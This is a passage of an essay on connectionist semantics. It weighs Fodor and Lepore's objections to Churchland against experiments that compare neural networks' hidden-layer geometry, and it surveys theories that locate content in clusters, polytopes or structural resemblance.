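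Explaining Joan's action by her desire for water and her belief about water requires sameness of content only within her own mind. Generalising from Joan to John is harder. Block regards this as the major problem with holism, because two believers would hardly ever have a state with the same content, so psychology could hardly generalise about them. A similarity theorist can propose looser laws that cover everyone whose concepts are close enough. Fodor and Lepore would then ask in what respect the concepts have to be close. They argue that much of thinking consists in responding very differently to things that are nearly alike. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it calls for a very different response from one without, but the two can look very similar, partly because the tiger's stripes camouflage it.

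The tiger example is less of a problem for Churchland than Fodor and Lepore suggest, because training can push a network's states for two similar scenes far apart when the scenes call for different responses. But their point that things are similar only in certain respects applies to simple recognition as well as to belief and desire. An animal has to react in opposite ways to two scenes that differ only in a few stripes, so any similarity theory must specify which differences count and how much.

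Fodor and Lepore did not expect to persuade Churchland. They guessed that he would reject the traditional list of tasks for a semantic theory altogether, and they called the alternative "a pig in a poke", since nobody could yet say which new problems his kind of semantics would solve. In a 1998 passage that Calvo Garzon quotes, however, Churchland promised that his account would do "what we have always expected a semantic theory to do", and claimed that it gave a criterion for accurate translation between individuals.

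## Colour and face networks compared by the distances between their states

Churchland rested that claim largely on experiments by Laakso and Cottrell. They proposed that two points in different activation spaces represent the same thing if each has the same pattern of distances to the other points in its own space. Churchland called the results "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore's challenge, in a passage that they quote.

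### Correlating two lists of distances

Researchers could already use cluster analysis to examine how the points in a hidden layer are arranged. It joins the closest points into small groups, joins nearby groups into larger ones, and draws the result as a tree. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg applied it to NETtalk, their network that learned to pronounce written English. The tree grouped the hard "c" with "k" and put vowels and consonants on separate branches. One can compare the trees of two networks by eye, but Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to quantify the comparison.

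Their own method works on the distances directly:

1. Give both networks the same m stimuli and record the hidden-layer point that each stimulus produces.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of points, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Put the two lists in the same order, so that the distance between the first and second stimuli comes first in both, and so on.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the lists.

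Let xᵢ be the distance between the i-th pair of stimuli in one network and yᵢ the distance between the same pair in the other. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The score equals 1 if plotting one list against the other gives a rising straight line, and −1 if the line falls. A value near 0 means that the distance between two stimuli in one network is almost useless for predicting their distance in the other. We can call this score the distance correlation, although statisticians also use that name for a different quantity.

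Several differences between networks don't affect the score. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points together leaves every distance the same. Doubling all the distances doesn't change the correlation either, because only their variation around the average matters. And since a distance is a single number however many units a layer has, the method can compare a layer of three units with a layer of ten. Adding a copy of one unit, as in the earlier example with red, orange and blue, increases all the distances by nearly the same factor, so the correlation stays above 0.999. Later measures differ largely in which changes leave their scores unaffected.

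The method needs the same stimuli for both networks, since otherwise the two lists have no common order. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) names this as the method's only constraint.

Accounts differ on which score Laakso and Cottrell used in their fuller 2000 paper. Shea says the score compared only the rank order of the distances between samples, while Townsend says it was the same Pearson correlation as in the 1998 paper. The two scores differ when the distances in two networks have the same order but not the same proportions. Distances of 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 10, 11 and 20 in another match perfectly in rank, but their Pearson correlation is 0.91.

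### Churchland's own formula

Churchland also proposed a measure of his own in 1998, though he didn't test it on any networks. He imagined joining the prototype points in each network with straight lines to form a solid figure, and comparing the two figures line by line. If AB is the length of the line between A and B in one network, and A′B′ is the length of the corresponding line in the other, then

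Similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

Each fraction is 0 when the two lengths are equal and approaches 1 when one is far longer than the other.

Suppose a network has three concepts, A, B and C, with distances AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5. In a second network the distances are 6, 8 and 10, so the triangle has the same shape at twice the size. Dividing the difference between each pair of corresponding distances by their sum gives 3/9, 4/12 and 5/15, all one third. The similarity is one minus the mean of these fractions, or 0.67. In a third network the distances are 5, 4 and 3, so the first network's closest pair is the farthest apart. Compared with the first network, the fractions are 2/8, 0 and 2/8, and the similarity is 0.83.

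| Distances compared with 3, 4, 5 | Distance correlation | Churchland's formula | Churchland's formula, corrected for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 3 | −1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two measures therefore rank the pairs in opposite order. Churchland noticed that his formula was sensitive to overall size and suggested a correction, shown in the last column. The correction multiplies the second network's lengths by the first network's total length divided by the second's, which is 12/24 for the doubled triangle. This puts the pairs in the right order, but a network that reverses the distances still scores 0.83.

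That high score is typical of the formula, which gives small fractions whenever all the distances are similar. If every distance in both networks lies between 9 and 11, no fraction can exceed 2/20, so the similarity is at least 0.9, even if the closest pairs of concepts in one network are the farthest apart in the other.

The 5, 4, 3 triangle also has the same shape and size as the 3, 4, 5 triangle, but with A and C swapped. This is a problem for another of Churchland's suggestions, that we may not need to know beforehand which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. He imagined two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys, and argued that there would generally be only one way to fit one network's figure onto the other's. In the three-concept example, his procedure would fit the triangles together perfectly but wrongly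 match A with C. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this mistake by labelling each point with the stimulus that produced it.

With more points, a perfect but wrong fit becomes less likely. Townsend cites a 2012 brain-imaging experiment in which Rajeev Raizada and Andrew Connolly compared six people's responses to eight categories of stimulus. They treated each person's eight activity patterns in turn as unlabelled, tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the labels, and kept the one that best matched the other people's average pattern of similarities. They got 44 of 48 labels right, while guessing would get about six. This is good evidence that relative position can often identify a state, at least among members of one species responding to the same categories.

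### Colour networks with different inputs

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample consisted of 61 readings of the light it reflected, at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. They encoded the samples in four ways and thought of networks with different encodings as different "species" with different sense organs:

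- The "real" encoding used 12 of the 61 readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding turned each of those 12 readings into an eight-digit binary number, which took 96 input units.
- The "gaussian" encoding turned each reading into a bump of activation spread over five units, or 60 units in all.
- The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's number in the data set, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit.

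The first experiment used five networks for each encoding, all with three hidden units but different random starting weights. The networks were compared by correlating the distances between their states for all 627 samples, which gave 196,251 distances per network. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings also agreed well, with correlations above 0.8 among the real, binary and gaussian encodings. Correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

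This is weaker evidence of agreement between species than it seems, because three of the four encodings were already alike. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to differ, but when they applied the same measure to the inputs, the real and gaussian encodings correlated at nearly 1, and the binary encoding correlated at about 0.6 with each. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others.

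The sequential encoding gave networks only a number for each sample, with no information about light. The data set listed the samples by colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows, so a sample's number was a good clue to its colour, and the networks learned which numbers went with which colour names. Any resemblance between their hidden layers and those of the other networks must come from sorting the same samples into the same groups, because the networks shared no sensitivity to wavelengths.

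The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. It used the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and a variant of the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the mean correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. Ten more networks per encoding, all with five hidden units but different starting weights, had mean correlations of 0.929 and 0.944. The size of the hidden layer therefore made very little difference to the correlation between networks with the same inputs. The hidden layers' mean correlation with the inputs was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so they had not just copied the inputs.

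But between networks with different encodings, the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. In this experiment they could stop a network after 500 passes through the data, whereas the first experiment allowed up to 10,000. They may be right, but they did not report training the same networks for longer to check. So their conclusion that individuals with different sense organs may represent the world in similar ways depends mainly on the first experiment, where most of the sense organs were similar.

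Even so, they called their measure "a robust criterion of content similarity". Fodor and Lepore replied that it compares neural spaces, not semantic ones. But to decide whether similar geometry means similar content, we first need to know how much of their geometry two networks must share to get a high score.

### Face networks that agree only on who is who

Townsend repeated the experiments from the 2000 paper and obtained similar results, then extended the method to face recognition using two sets of photographs. The CAFE set had 80 photographs of ten people, each with eight facial expressions. The Yale set had 165 photographs of 15 people under 11 conditions, such as different lighting or wearing glasses. Unlike the network Churchland described, the face networks had one output unit per person and none for sex, and training adjusted their hidden layers to the task of naming people.

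For each data set, Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units, the number in Churchland's example. Another 105 networks had between 5 and 25 hidden units, with five networks of each size. Townsend calculated three distance correlations for every pair of networks within a group. The first, which is the original method, uses the distances between all photographs. The second uses only the prototype points, one per person, to test whether two networks place the same people close together. The third uses the photographs of one person at a time.

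| Average distance correlation | 5–25 units, CAFE | 5–25 units, Yale | 80 units, CAFE | 80 units, Yale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Prototype points | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Photographs of the same person | below 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

By the original method, the smaller networks look very similar to one another, but they differ almost completely in which people they represent as similar. Poor training can't explain this, since on average they identified the person in about 98 per cent of new CAFE photographs and 95 per cent of new Yale ones.

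The 80 CAFE photographs form 3,160 pairs, of which 280 show the same person and 2,880 show different people. To name people correctly, a network has to bring photographs of one person together and keep photographs of different people apart. The same 280 distances therefore tend to be short in every successful network, and the other 2,880 tend to be long. This contrast alone can produce a high correlation between two networks' distances, even if the long distances in one network are unrelated to the long distances in the other.

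A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a fraction p of the pairs show the same person, and that in both networks the average long distance exceeds the average short one by g. Suppose also that the individual distances scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of s, and that the scatter in one network is unrelated to the scatter in the other. The correlation is then

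r = p(1 − p)g² / [p(1 − p)g² + s²]

For CAFE, p is 280/3,160, or 0.089. If the scatter s is 13 per cent of the gap g, the correlation is 0.83, the same as Townsend's figure. The Yale photographs form 13,530 pairs, of which 825 show the same person, so p is 0.061. The same scatter gives a correlation of 0.77, close to the 0.74 that Townsend found. The 13 per cent is an assumption chosen to fit the CAFE result. But the model shows that two networks can reach scores like these while agreeing only on which photographs show the same person.

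The model also casts doubt on the main result of the colour experiments. With five colour groups of roughly equal size, about a fifth of all pairs share a colour. If the scatter is a tenth of the gap, the correlation is 0.94, slightly above the 0.934 that Laakso and Cottrell reported. Their networks could in principle have achieved that score by agreeing only on the five groups. Churchland's theory requires more agreement than this, because it holds that the content of a state depends on its position relative to other states. Two networks that share the concept of red should therefore also agree on whether red lies nearer to purple or to green.

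His own formula would not have shown the disagreement among the small face networks at all. When Townsend applied it to their prototype points, with the correction for size, it gave 0.94 for CAFE and 0.93 for Yale, where the distance correlation was 0.07. As in the example with distances between 9 and 11, the prototypes for different people probably all lie at fairly similar distances from one another, and the formula then gives a high score whatever the pattern.

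It is less clear why the small networks disagreed. Townsend suggests that they may have been too small to encode relations between people that the task did not require. Training also tends to push hidden activations towards the edges and corners of the space, as Laakso and Cottrell pointed out in 2006 and as Townsend's plots of colour networks show. In a small layer, the random starting weights could then determine which people end up in neighbouring corners. Some of the difference between 0.07 and 0.8 might also arise because the group of small networks mixed 21 layer sizes, while the other group had only one.

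The agreement among the 80-unit networks also needs explaining, since nothing in their training rewarded it. They may have learned the same facts about which faces are alike. A less interesting explanation is that the agreement comes from the photographs themselves. Passing inputs through many random weights tends to roughly preserve the distances between them, so a wide hidden layer may start out with much of the arrangement that the photographs had as patterns of pixels. If training changed that arrangement only moderately, different networks would agree because they all started with similar arrangements. Correlating the distances between the photographs with those in the hidden layer would help to decide between these explanations.

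The shared arrangement also may not correspond to how people see faces. In one 80-unit CAFE network, Townsend identified the two people whose prototypes were closest together and the two whose prototypes were farthest apart. It was unclear whether human observers would find the first pair more alike than the second. The prototypes also did not necessarily group by sex, whereas they do in Churchland's drawing of the original face network.

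The small networks are the more troubling case for a theory that defines content by relative position. They recognise the same people almost perfectly, so it is natural to say that each has a state that represents, for instance, the third person in the data set. But that state has different neighbours in each network. Churchland would have to either say that the networks hardly share this content or accept that two states can share a content without having similar positions.

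### Hue, lightness and saturation

Townsend's colour networks are much better evidence for Churchland. Townsend used two sets of colour samples from the Munsell system, which classifies colours by hue, lightness (Munsell's "value") and saturation ("chroma"). One was the set of 627 samples that Laakso and Cottrell had used. The other had 1,269 samples, with 421 readings for each and ten hues instead of five. Townsend trained 660 networks, each to sort the samples in one set by hue, lightness or saturation. Most had between 5 and 25 hidden units. The group that sorted the 627 samples by hue also included networks with only two, and that group averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy. Laakso and Cottrell's two-unit networks therefore failed because of their training, not because two units are too few for the task.

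Among networks with the same task and data, the average correlation between prototype points ranged from 0.92 to 0.98. These networks grouped the samples in the same way and also placed the same groups close together. For the five hues, this removes the doubt about the earlier experiments by showing that networks that sort these samples by hue do arrange the colours similarly. The correlations for samples within one category were lower, from 0.48 to 0.81. Even this moderate agreement is notable, because the task did not require any particular arrangement of the members of a category.

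Comparisons between tasks show how far the inputs alone could explain this. When two networks received the same samples but one sorted them by hue and the other by lightness, the correlation over all points was only 0.17 for the smaller data set and 0.07 for the larger. Hue and saturation networks were more alike, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.40. If the hidden layers had only passed on the structure of the spectra, all these networks would have looked similar whatever their task, so training on the task clearly changed how the points were arranged.

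However, the input already contained part of the order among the categories. Townsend also averaged the input readings for each category and compared these input prototypes with the prototypes in the hidden layer. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. Churchland could welcome this, because he expected people who live in a common world to develop similar activation spaces. But it means that the agreement between networks depends at least partly on the input they received.

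Calvo Garzon objected in 2003 that it is unrealistic to require both networks to receive the same stimuli, since people learn the same concept from different examples. Townsend replies that we can compare the prototypes of two networks even if they have no samples in common. As a partial test, Townsend compared the networks that had learned five hues with those that had learned ten. The two groups had different numbers of inputs, and their samples only partly overlapped. The correlation between the prototypes of the five shared hues was 0.90. This method still requires someone to decide that "red" in one network corresponds to "red" in the other. Townsend could use the output labels to do this, but people's concepts have no labels assigned by an experimenter.

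Finally, Townsend compared the networks with the colours themselves. The Munsell system arranges hues in a circle, so Townsend spaced them evenly around one, and placed the levels of lightness and saturation along straight lines. The distances in these figures correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the distances between the networks' prototypes. The training data had included only each sample's category, not the similarities between categories, such as red being closer to yellow than to green.

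The correlation of 0.89 for five hues shows little more than that neighbouring hues lie closer together, because five points spaced evenly around a circle have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for the rest. Ten hues make a more demanding test, with five different distances, and the correlation there was 0.97.

Colours may produce better agreement than faces because they vary continuously. A reddish yellow reflects light much as a yellowish red does, so borderline samples like these lead any network that learns from the spectra to represent neighbouring hues close together. Ten people in a set of photographs have no such borderline cases and no natural order, so a small network can arrange them in many different ways.

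## Whether matching geometry amounts to matching content

Colour networks with the same task arrange hues similarly, but it doesn't follow that their representations of red have the same content. Fodor and Lepore devoted the second half of their 1999 paper to this point. They had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, and in their view Churchland had explained only how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states.

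### Neurons and properties as axes

Their original challenge concerned semantic spaces, in which each axis stands for a property. Placing rocks high on the hardness axis represents them as hard. In a neural space, each axis stands for a neuron or unit, and a position on it is that unit's level of activation. An activation of 0.9 in the third unit of a hidden layer is not, by itself, a belief about anything.

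An activation space is a neural space, with one axis for the activity of each unit. Fodor and Lepore thought that Churchland had confused spaces of this kind with spaces whose axes are properties of the things represented, and they found signs of this in his drawings. One cube in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* has properties of faces on its axes, and another has neurons. The two kinds of space would coincide if each unit responded to one nameable property, but the units of the face recogniser responded to whole faces.

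Physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, does not by itself close the gap. Token physicalism identifies each individual mental state with an individual brain state. It implies that Joan's present thought about rocks is some state of her brain, but not which state of John's brain, if any, has the same content. Type physicalism identifies kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state, so two brains in the same kind of state share a content. This helps Churchland only if states with matching patterns of distances belong to the same kind in the relevant sense, which is the point in dispute. Fodor and Lepore conclude that he needs a separate argument that states at similar neural positions have similar contents, and that he never gave one.

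Fodor and Lepore also doubted that contents correspond to kinds of brain state within a single person. Someone may think that a thing is red, decide to paint the cat red, or reflect that red is as far from green as blue is from yellow. If contents did correspond to kinds of brain state, these three thoughts would have to share a brain state for the concept of red, and Fodor and Lepore knew of no evidence for such a state.

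Churchland can answer that he is proposing an identity rather than confusing two things. On his later theory, relations in the neural space are what make states similar in content, and experiments can count for or against this. Townsend's colour networks, whose distances matched the Munsell arrangement, support it, while the small face networks count against it. But a correlation between neural distances and similarities of meaning doesn't show that the distances constitute the meaning.

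### A shared subspace and a flight response

Churchland suggested that we can compare figures of the same shape in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, since each figure lies in a subspace. Fodor and Lepore took this to mean that a smaller space can fit inside a larger one with its states, and so its contents, intact. They replied with an example in which Joan's semantic space has only three axes, for hardness, blackness and heaviness, and John's has the same three plus one for animacy. Their concepts of a rock coincide in the shared subspace, but they hardly seem alike, because John believes that rocks are more animate than turtles.

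Invented coordinates show which kind of comparison this undermines:

| | Hardness | Blackness | Heaviness | Animacy (John only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Brick | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Turtle | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For Joan, rock lies 0.14 from brick and 0.42 from turtle. For John, the distances are 0.91 and 0.52, so rock is closer to turtle than to brick. The correlation between Joan's and John's distances among the three concepts is about −0.95. The example therefore counts against comparisons confined to a shared subspace, but not against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses every axis of both spaces and would detect the difference.

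We could not use the measure to determine whether John has a different concept of a rock or the same concept and a strange belief. Fodor and Lepore raise the same question about Homer, who knew that water is wet and drinkable and that it freezes in winter. His concept resembled ours in these respects, but ours also belongs to a theory that he lacked. Even an exact measurement of the difference would not settle how much of it is a difference in meaning.

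They then argue that the idea of fitting one space inside another fails even for brain states. They assume that a brain state's kind depends on its function. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain makes an animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and preserve the connections among them, they can still produce that pattern. But it may no longer cause flight, or do anything at all, because its effects depend on the other neurons that receive it.

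The distances between states in a layer leave out what the rest of the network does with those states. For example, if we swap the connections to the face recogniser's "male" and "female" output units, every point in the hidden layer stays where it was, but each region now produces the opposite answer. Laakso and Cottrell's networks avoided this problem because they all gave the same answers to the same samples.

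### Rival translations with the same geometry

Calvo Garzon grants Churchland an objective measure of conceptual similarity and asks whether it would single out one correct translation. The triangles with distances 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3 give a reason for doubt, since without labels they match perfectly once we translate A as C and C as A. A triangle with two equal sides raises a bigger problem, because it fits onto a copy of itself in two ways.

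Calvo Garzon's example comes from Quine, who imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", because the two are always present together. Quine concluded that no fact settles which things the word refers to.

To apply this to Churchland, Calvo Garzon turns to simple recurrent networks, which take in a sentence word by word and retain a trace of the earlier words. Each sentence then produces a path through activation space. Churchland had proposed that two such networks have the same conceptual organisation if some rotation, shift or reflection makes their corresponding paths coincide. Calvo Garzon imagines four networks:

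- Network N learns the foreign sentences "Blanco gavagai" and "Blanco gato", which speakers use for white rabbits and white cats.
- Network A learns "There is a white rabbit" and "There is a white cat".
- Network B learns "There is an undetached part of a white rabbit" and "There is a white cat".
- Network C learns "There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part" and the corresponding sentence about cats.

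He expects A's paths to match N's, because "white" is related to "rabbit" and "cat" in the same way. He expects B's paths not to match, because B's sentences treat the two animals differently. But network C treats them alike, so he expects it to fit N as well as A does. The geometry would then support neither "rabbit" nor "99% undetached rabbit part" over the other. Adding causal links wouldn't help, because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees 99 per cent of one.

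Churchland replied in correspondence that network C would need additional vocabulary for fractions, parts and wholes, which might put extra "kinks" and "elbows" in its paths. Calvo Garzon answered that English already contains this vocabulary, so network A would have it once it had learned the whole language. He ran no simulations to test this. The sentences in his example also differ in length, which could affect the paths even if the networks shared a vocabulary.

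Length no longer matters if we coin a single word for the odd concept, as Calvo Garzon does with "99%-urp". If network C receives the coined word wherever network A receives "rabbit", and the input code gives each word its own unit, the two networks have the same task and differ only in the name we give one input unit. Trained the same way from the same starting weights, they would have identical geometries.

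This is a problem for Churchland's claim to have a criterion of accurate translation, but his critics face it too. If rabbits cause someone's "rabbit" thoughts, so do 99 per cent rabbit parts, and Fodor's causal theory has to explain why the thoughts are about rabbits rather than those parts. Human translators also manage to translate without having solved Quine's problem of indeterminacy.

### Where the labels come from

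The more elementary problem of the two triangles disappears once we know which state in one network corresponds to which in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they paired the states that the same colour sample had produced. Churchland also pairs paths by their causes, "as identified by what sensory inputs activate them" (quoted in Calvo Garzon). But if two states are counterparts because they share a cause, a causal relation has identified them before anyone compares distances. Fodor and Lepore can then ask, as they did about redness and dogs, why the cause doesn't settle the content by itself.

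A defender can treat the stimuli as evidence of which states correspond, rather than as what makes them correspond. But then the arrangement of states has to determine the correspondence on its own, at least in principle. Three states aren't enough if we compare only the order of their distances, because we can always pair the corners of two triangles with unequal sides so that the longest sides match and the shortest sides match.

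The chance of a false match falls quickly as the number of states grows. Four states have six distances, which can be ranked by size in 720 orders, and they can be paired with another four states in 24 ways. If all orders were equally likely, one arrangement in 30 would match another by chance under some pairing. With five states, the chance is one in 30,240. Raizada and Connolly's success in identifying brain responses without labels is therefore less surprising than it may seem, but symmetrical arrangements would remain ambiguous however many states they had.

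The sequential networks in the colour experiments raise a different difficulty because they received only catalogue numbers as input. If we judge by the geometry of their hidden layers in the first experiment, they largely shared the other networks' contents. On a causal theory, their states would more plausibly represent places in a list. The causal account seems better here, since these networks would not respond to a yellow surface without a number attached.

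### Networks with different histories

In his other reply, Calvo Garzon returns to collateral information. He points out that the colour experiments don't show that people with different experiences arrange their concepts alike, because all the networks compared learned from the same data set. Cottrell told him that the simulations were never meant to show this.

Training two networks on different examples need not prevent agreement between them if each set is a fair sample of the domain. In his addition task, Calvo Garzon expects poor agreement when one set of examples is lopsided, but good agreement when the networks learn from different sets of evenly spread pairs. Townsend's comparison of networks that learned five and ten hues is an example of the second case, since both sets of samples covered the same range of lightness and saturation. Townsend did not compare networks equivalent to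 Calvo Garzon's dog breeder and beginner.

A poor correlation in the addition task would also be hard to interpret. Calvo Garzon suggests networks with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. If the hidden units pass on weighted sums, one network could copy each input to its own hidden unit and add them at the output. Another could add them at the first hidden unit and leave the other idle. The input pairs (0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1) would be 0.42 apart in the first network's hidden-unit space and at the same point in the second's, although both networks add perfectly and may have learned from the same examples. An experimenter would also have to compare networks trained on the same examples to find out how much of the difference comes from the training data.

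### Clusters as carriers of content

Despite these difficulties, some narrower feature of the geometry could still carry content. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) urges philosophers to be explicit about which entities in a network are supposed to have content. He proposes clusters, which are groups of activation points that lie close together and relatively far from other points.

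Shea had developed this view in his 2003 thesis, where he began with the fact that trained networks often classify new samples correctly. A new sample may differ at the input from every training sample and still produce a hidden state that falls into an existing cluster. He argues that this would be a coincidence unless the new sample shared some relevant property with the training samples in that cluster.

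His rule for content starts from the training samples that a network classifies correctly. A cluster represents the presented sample as having the property that the training samples in that cluster share and that distinguishes them from those in other clusters. The property must also be causally or constitutively relevant to the classification at the output, but it need not be an output category. NETtalk, for example, separated vowels from consonants, although its outputs were individual speech sounds. A network that Geoffrey Hinton trained to answer questions about family relationships became sensitive to people's ages and nationalities.

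The rule also accounts for error, which relative position alone did not. If a new sample that isn't a vowel falls into the vowel cluster, the network has misrepresented it. The geometry determines which state has a content, and the samples determine what that content is. Shea can therefore accept Fodor and Lepore's distinction between neural and semantic spaces. Two networks share a content when their clusters track the same property, even if the networks have different numbers of units. An additional axis matters only if it changes the clusters.

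Differences in collateral information are also less of a threat to shared content. The dog breeder and the beginner can both have a cluster that tracks dogs, even if one places dogs nearer to wolves and the other nearer to cats. The small face networks can likewise share a content for each person they recognise, even though they differed in which people they represented as similar.

Shea excludes artificial contents by restricting the rule to properties that can figure in causal laws or explanations. Otherwise a cluster of red samples might represent "red or blue or green or yellow", since every sample in it satisfies that description. He could use the same restriction to exclude "99 per cent rabbit parts", by arguing that rabbits form a natural kind and such parts don't. This requires an account of natural properties, for which he relies on other philosophers.

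The contents also derive from the output units, whose meaning the designer decides. Shea accepts this and suggests that in animals, goals from evolution or learning could take the designer's place. The rule cannot assign contents unless the outputs get their meaning from some such source.

To adopt this view, Churchland would have to give up a central claim of his own, that a state's content depends on its position among the others. The theory secures shared content by dropping that claim. Townsend points out that relations between clusters therefore play no part in determining their contents, and objects that the theory misses the consistent arrangement of hues across networks. Shea could reply that a feature can be consistent, and worth explaining, without being part of what each state represents.

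Clusters can also be hard to find, because some neighbouring groups in Townsend's small colour networks had little space between them. So a rule that depends on clusters needs a principle for deciding where one ends and the next begins.

### Polytopes as carriers of content

Feraz Azhar proposed a more exact way to draw the boundaries in 2016. Townsend illustrates it with a network whose two hidden units have outgoing weights of 2 and 3 and whose output unit has a bias of 0.3. The output changes from negative to positive along the line

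2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0

This line divides the hidden space into two regions. In higher dimensions, hyperplanes divide the space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Azhar assigns each polytope the input class that contributes most to the mutual information between classes and polytopes, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For an input class x and a polytope y, the contribution is

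P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x, y) is the probability that an input belongs to class x and falls into polytope y. Suppose there are five red and five green inputs, and all the red inputs and one green input fall into the same polytope. Red contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3), or 0.37, while green contributes −0.16. The polytope therefore represents red, and the green input in it counts as an error.

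Because the outgoing weights set the boundaries, Azhar has a partial answer to the flight example. If a larger brain no longer uses the pattern for anything, the boundary around it disappears, and so does the carrier of content. Swapping the "male" and "female" outputs would not change the boundaries or the contents, so the network would represent faces correctly in its hidden layer but give the wrong answers.

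With Azhar's polytopes, as with clusters, people can share a content even when their neighbouring concepts differ, provided the relevant regions carry information about the same class. But rabbits and 99 per cent rabbit parts are always present together, so they make the same contribution. Azhar would need something like Shea's restriction to choose between them. Polytopes are also less suited than clusters to intermediate categories such as NETtalk's vowels, because their boundaries follow the output categories.

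### Resemblance to the domain

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie again make relations between states central. In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute* (2006) and related work, they hold that a network's states represent a domain because relations among the states mirror relations among the things in it. Townsend explains this with maps. On a road map, distances between dots mirror distances between cities. On a weather map, the spacing of lines mirrors differences in air pressure, which isn't a spatial relation.

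O'Brien and Opie formally define one system of objects and relations as resembling another if at least some of its objects and relations correspond one-to-one to some in the other, so that whenever a relation holds in the first system, its counterpart holds in the second. They extended the idea to a network's weights. In networks with three hidden units that sorted samples into red, green and blue, the weights into each hidden unit had much the same profile as the average light spectrum of one of the colours. Townsend considers this hard to generalise because weights vary so much between networks.

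The approach answers Fodor and Lepore's complaint by holding that two networks share a content because both their geometries resemble the same domain, not merely because they match each other. If John places rocks among the animate things, we can say that his map of the domain is wrong, just as a road map can put a city in the wrong place. Differences in experience can likewise make one person's map less accurate than another's without making it a map of something else. But we can call a map wrong only if we already know which domain it maps and which point on it stands for rocks.

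The mathematician Max Newman identified the underlying problem in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that, whatever structure we choose, any collection with enough members has some relation with that structure. Suppose the distances between three states are 3, 4 and 5. We can define a relation on which a teapot and a treaty are 3 apart, the teapot and a river are 4 apart, and the treaty and the river are 5 apart, so that the states resemble these items perfectly. If any relation counts, structural resemblance requires little more than the right number of items.

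O'Brien and Opie require physical relations among a network's states, and they could exclude made-up relations, and with them the teapot, by requiring the relations in the domain to be equally real, such as similarity of colour. But real domains can also share a structure. Ten equally spaced hues on a circle have the same pattern of distances as ten equally spaced compass bearings. The circle also matches itself in 20 ways, because we can rotate it to any of ten positions, with or without reflecting it, so the distances alone can't show which state represents red. Townsend's comparison with the Munsell circle avoided this problem because the training labels had already matched each prototype to a hue. Human colour space is less regular than this ideal circle, so it may allow fewer false matches.

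Newman's objection largely does not apply to clusters and polytopes, because their contents depend on the inputs that activate them. A resemblance theory can likewise hold that causes determine which domain the states represent, while structure determines how they represent it. Relative position then plays a role in representation, but content still depends on external causes, a dependence Churchland later wanted to avoid.

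Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, add a requirement about use. Their notion of correspondence is even more permissive than O'Brien and Opie's, since two systems of classification can correspond even if the match holds for only some of their items and categories. But they hold that a mechanism represents something only if it refers to a target, identifies the target's characteristics and evaluates the information it has about them. It can evaluate this information by comparing several sources and detecting inconsistencies. For example, a program that reads scanned text may use the rest of a word to identify a smudged letter.

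On this view, a geometry that an experimenter finds but the network never uses would not count as a representation for the network. Mamak and Miłkowski accept that comparing distances can't by itself show that the network uses the geometry. An experimenter could test for use by changing the distances between a network's states and observing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Neither Laakso and Cottrell's correlations nor Townsend's include such a test. A colour network that only has to name the right category might do so just as well if its categories were arranged in a different order.

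## Matching layers across networks: what each similarity measure treats as the same

Neuroscientists compare brains with one another and with computer models much as Laakso and Cottrell compared colour networks, but they use patterns of brain activity in place of hidden-layer points. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) gave the approach its name, usually shortened to RSA. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, mentions Laakso and Cottrell's work as an earlier example and says that, intuitively, the method compares "the represented information, not the activity patterns themselves". Fodor and Lepore had denied that Laakso and Cottrell's measure does this.

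### The same 92 pictures for monkeys and people

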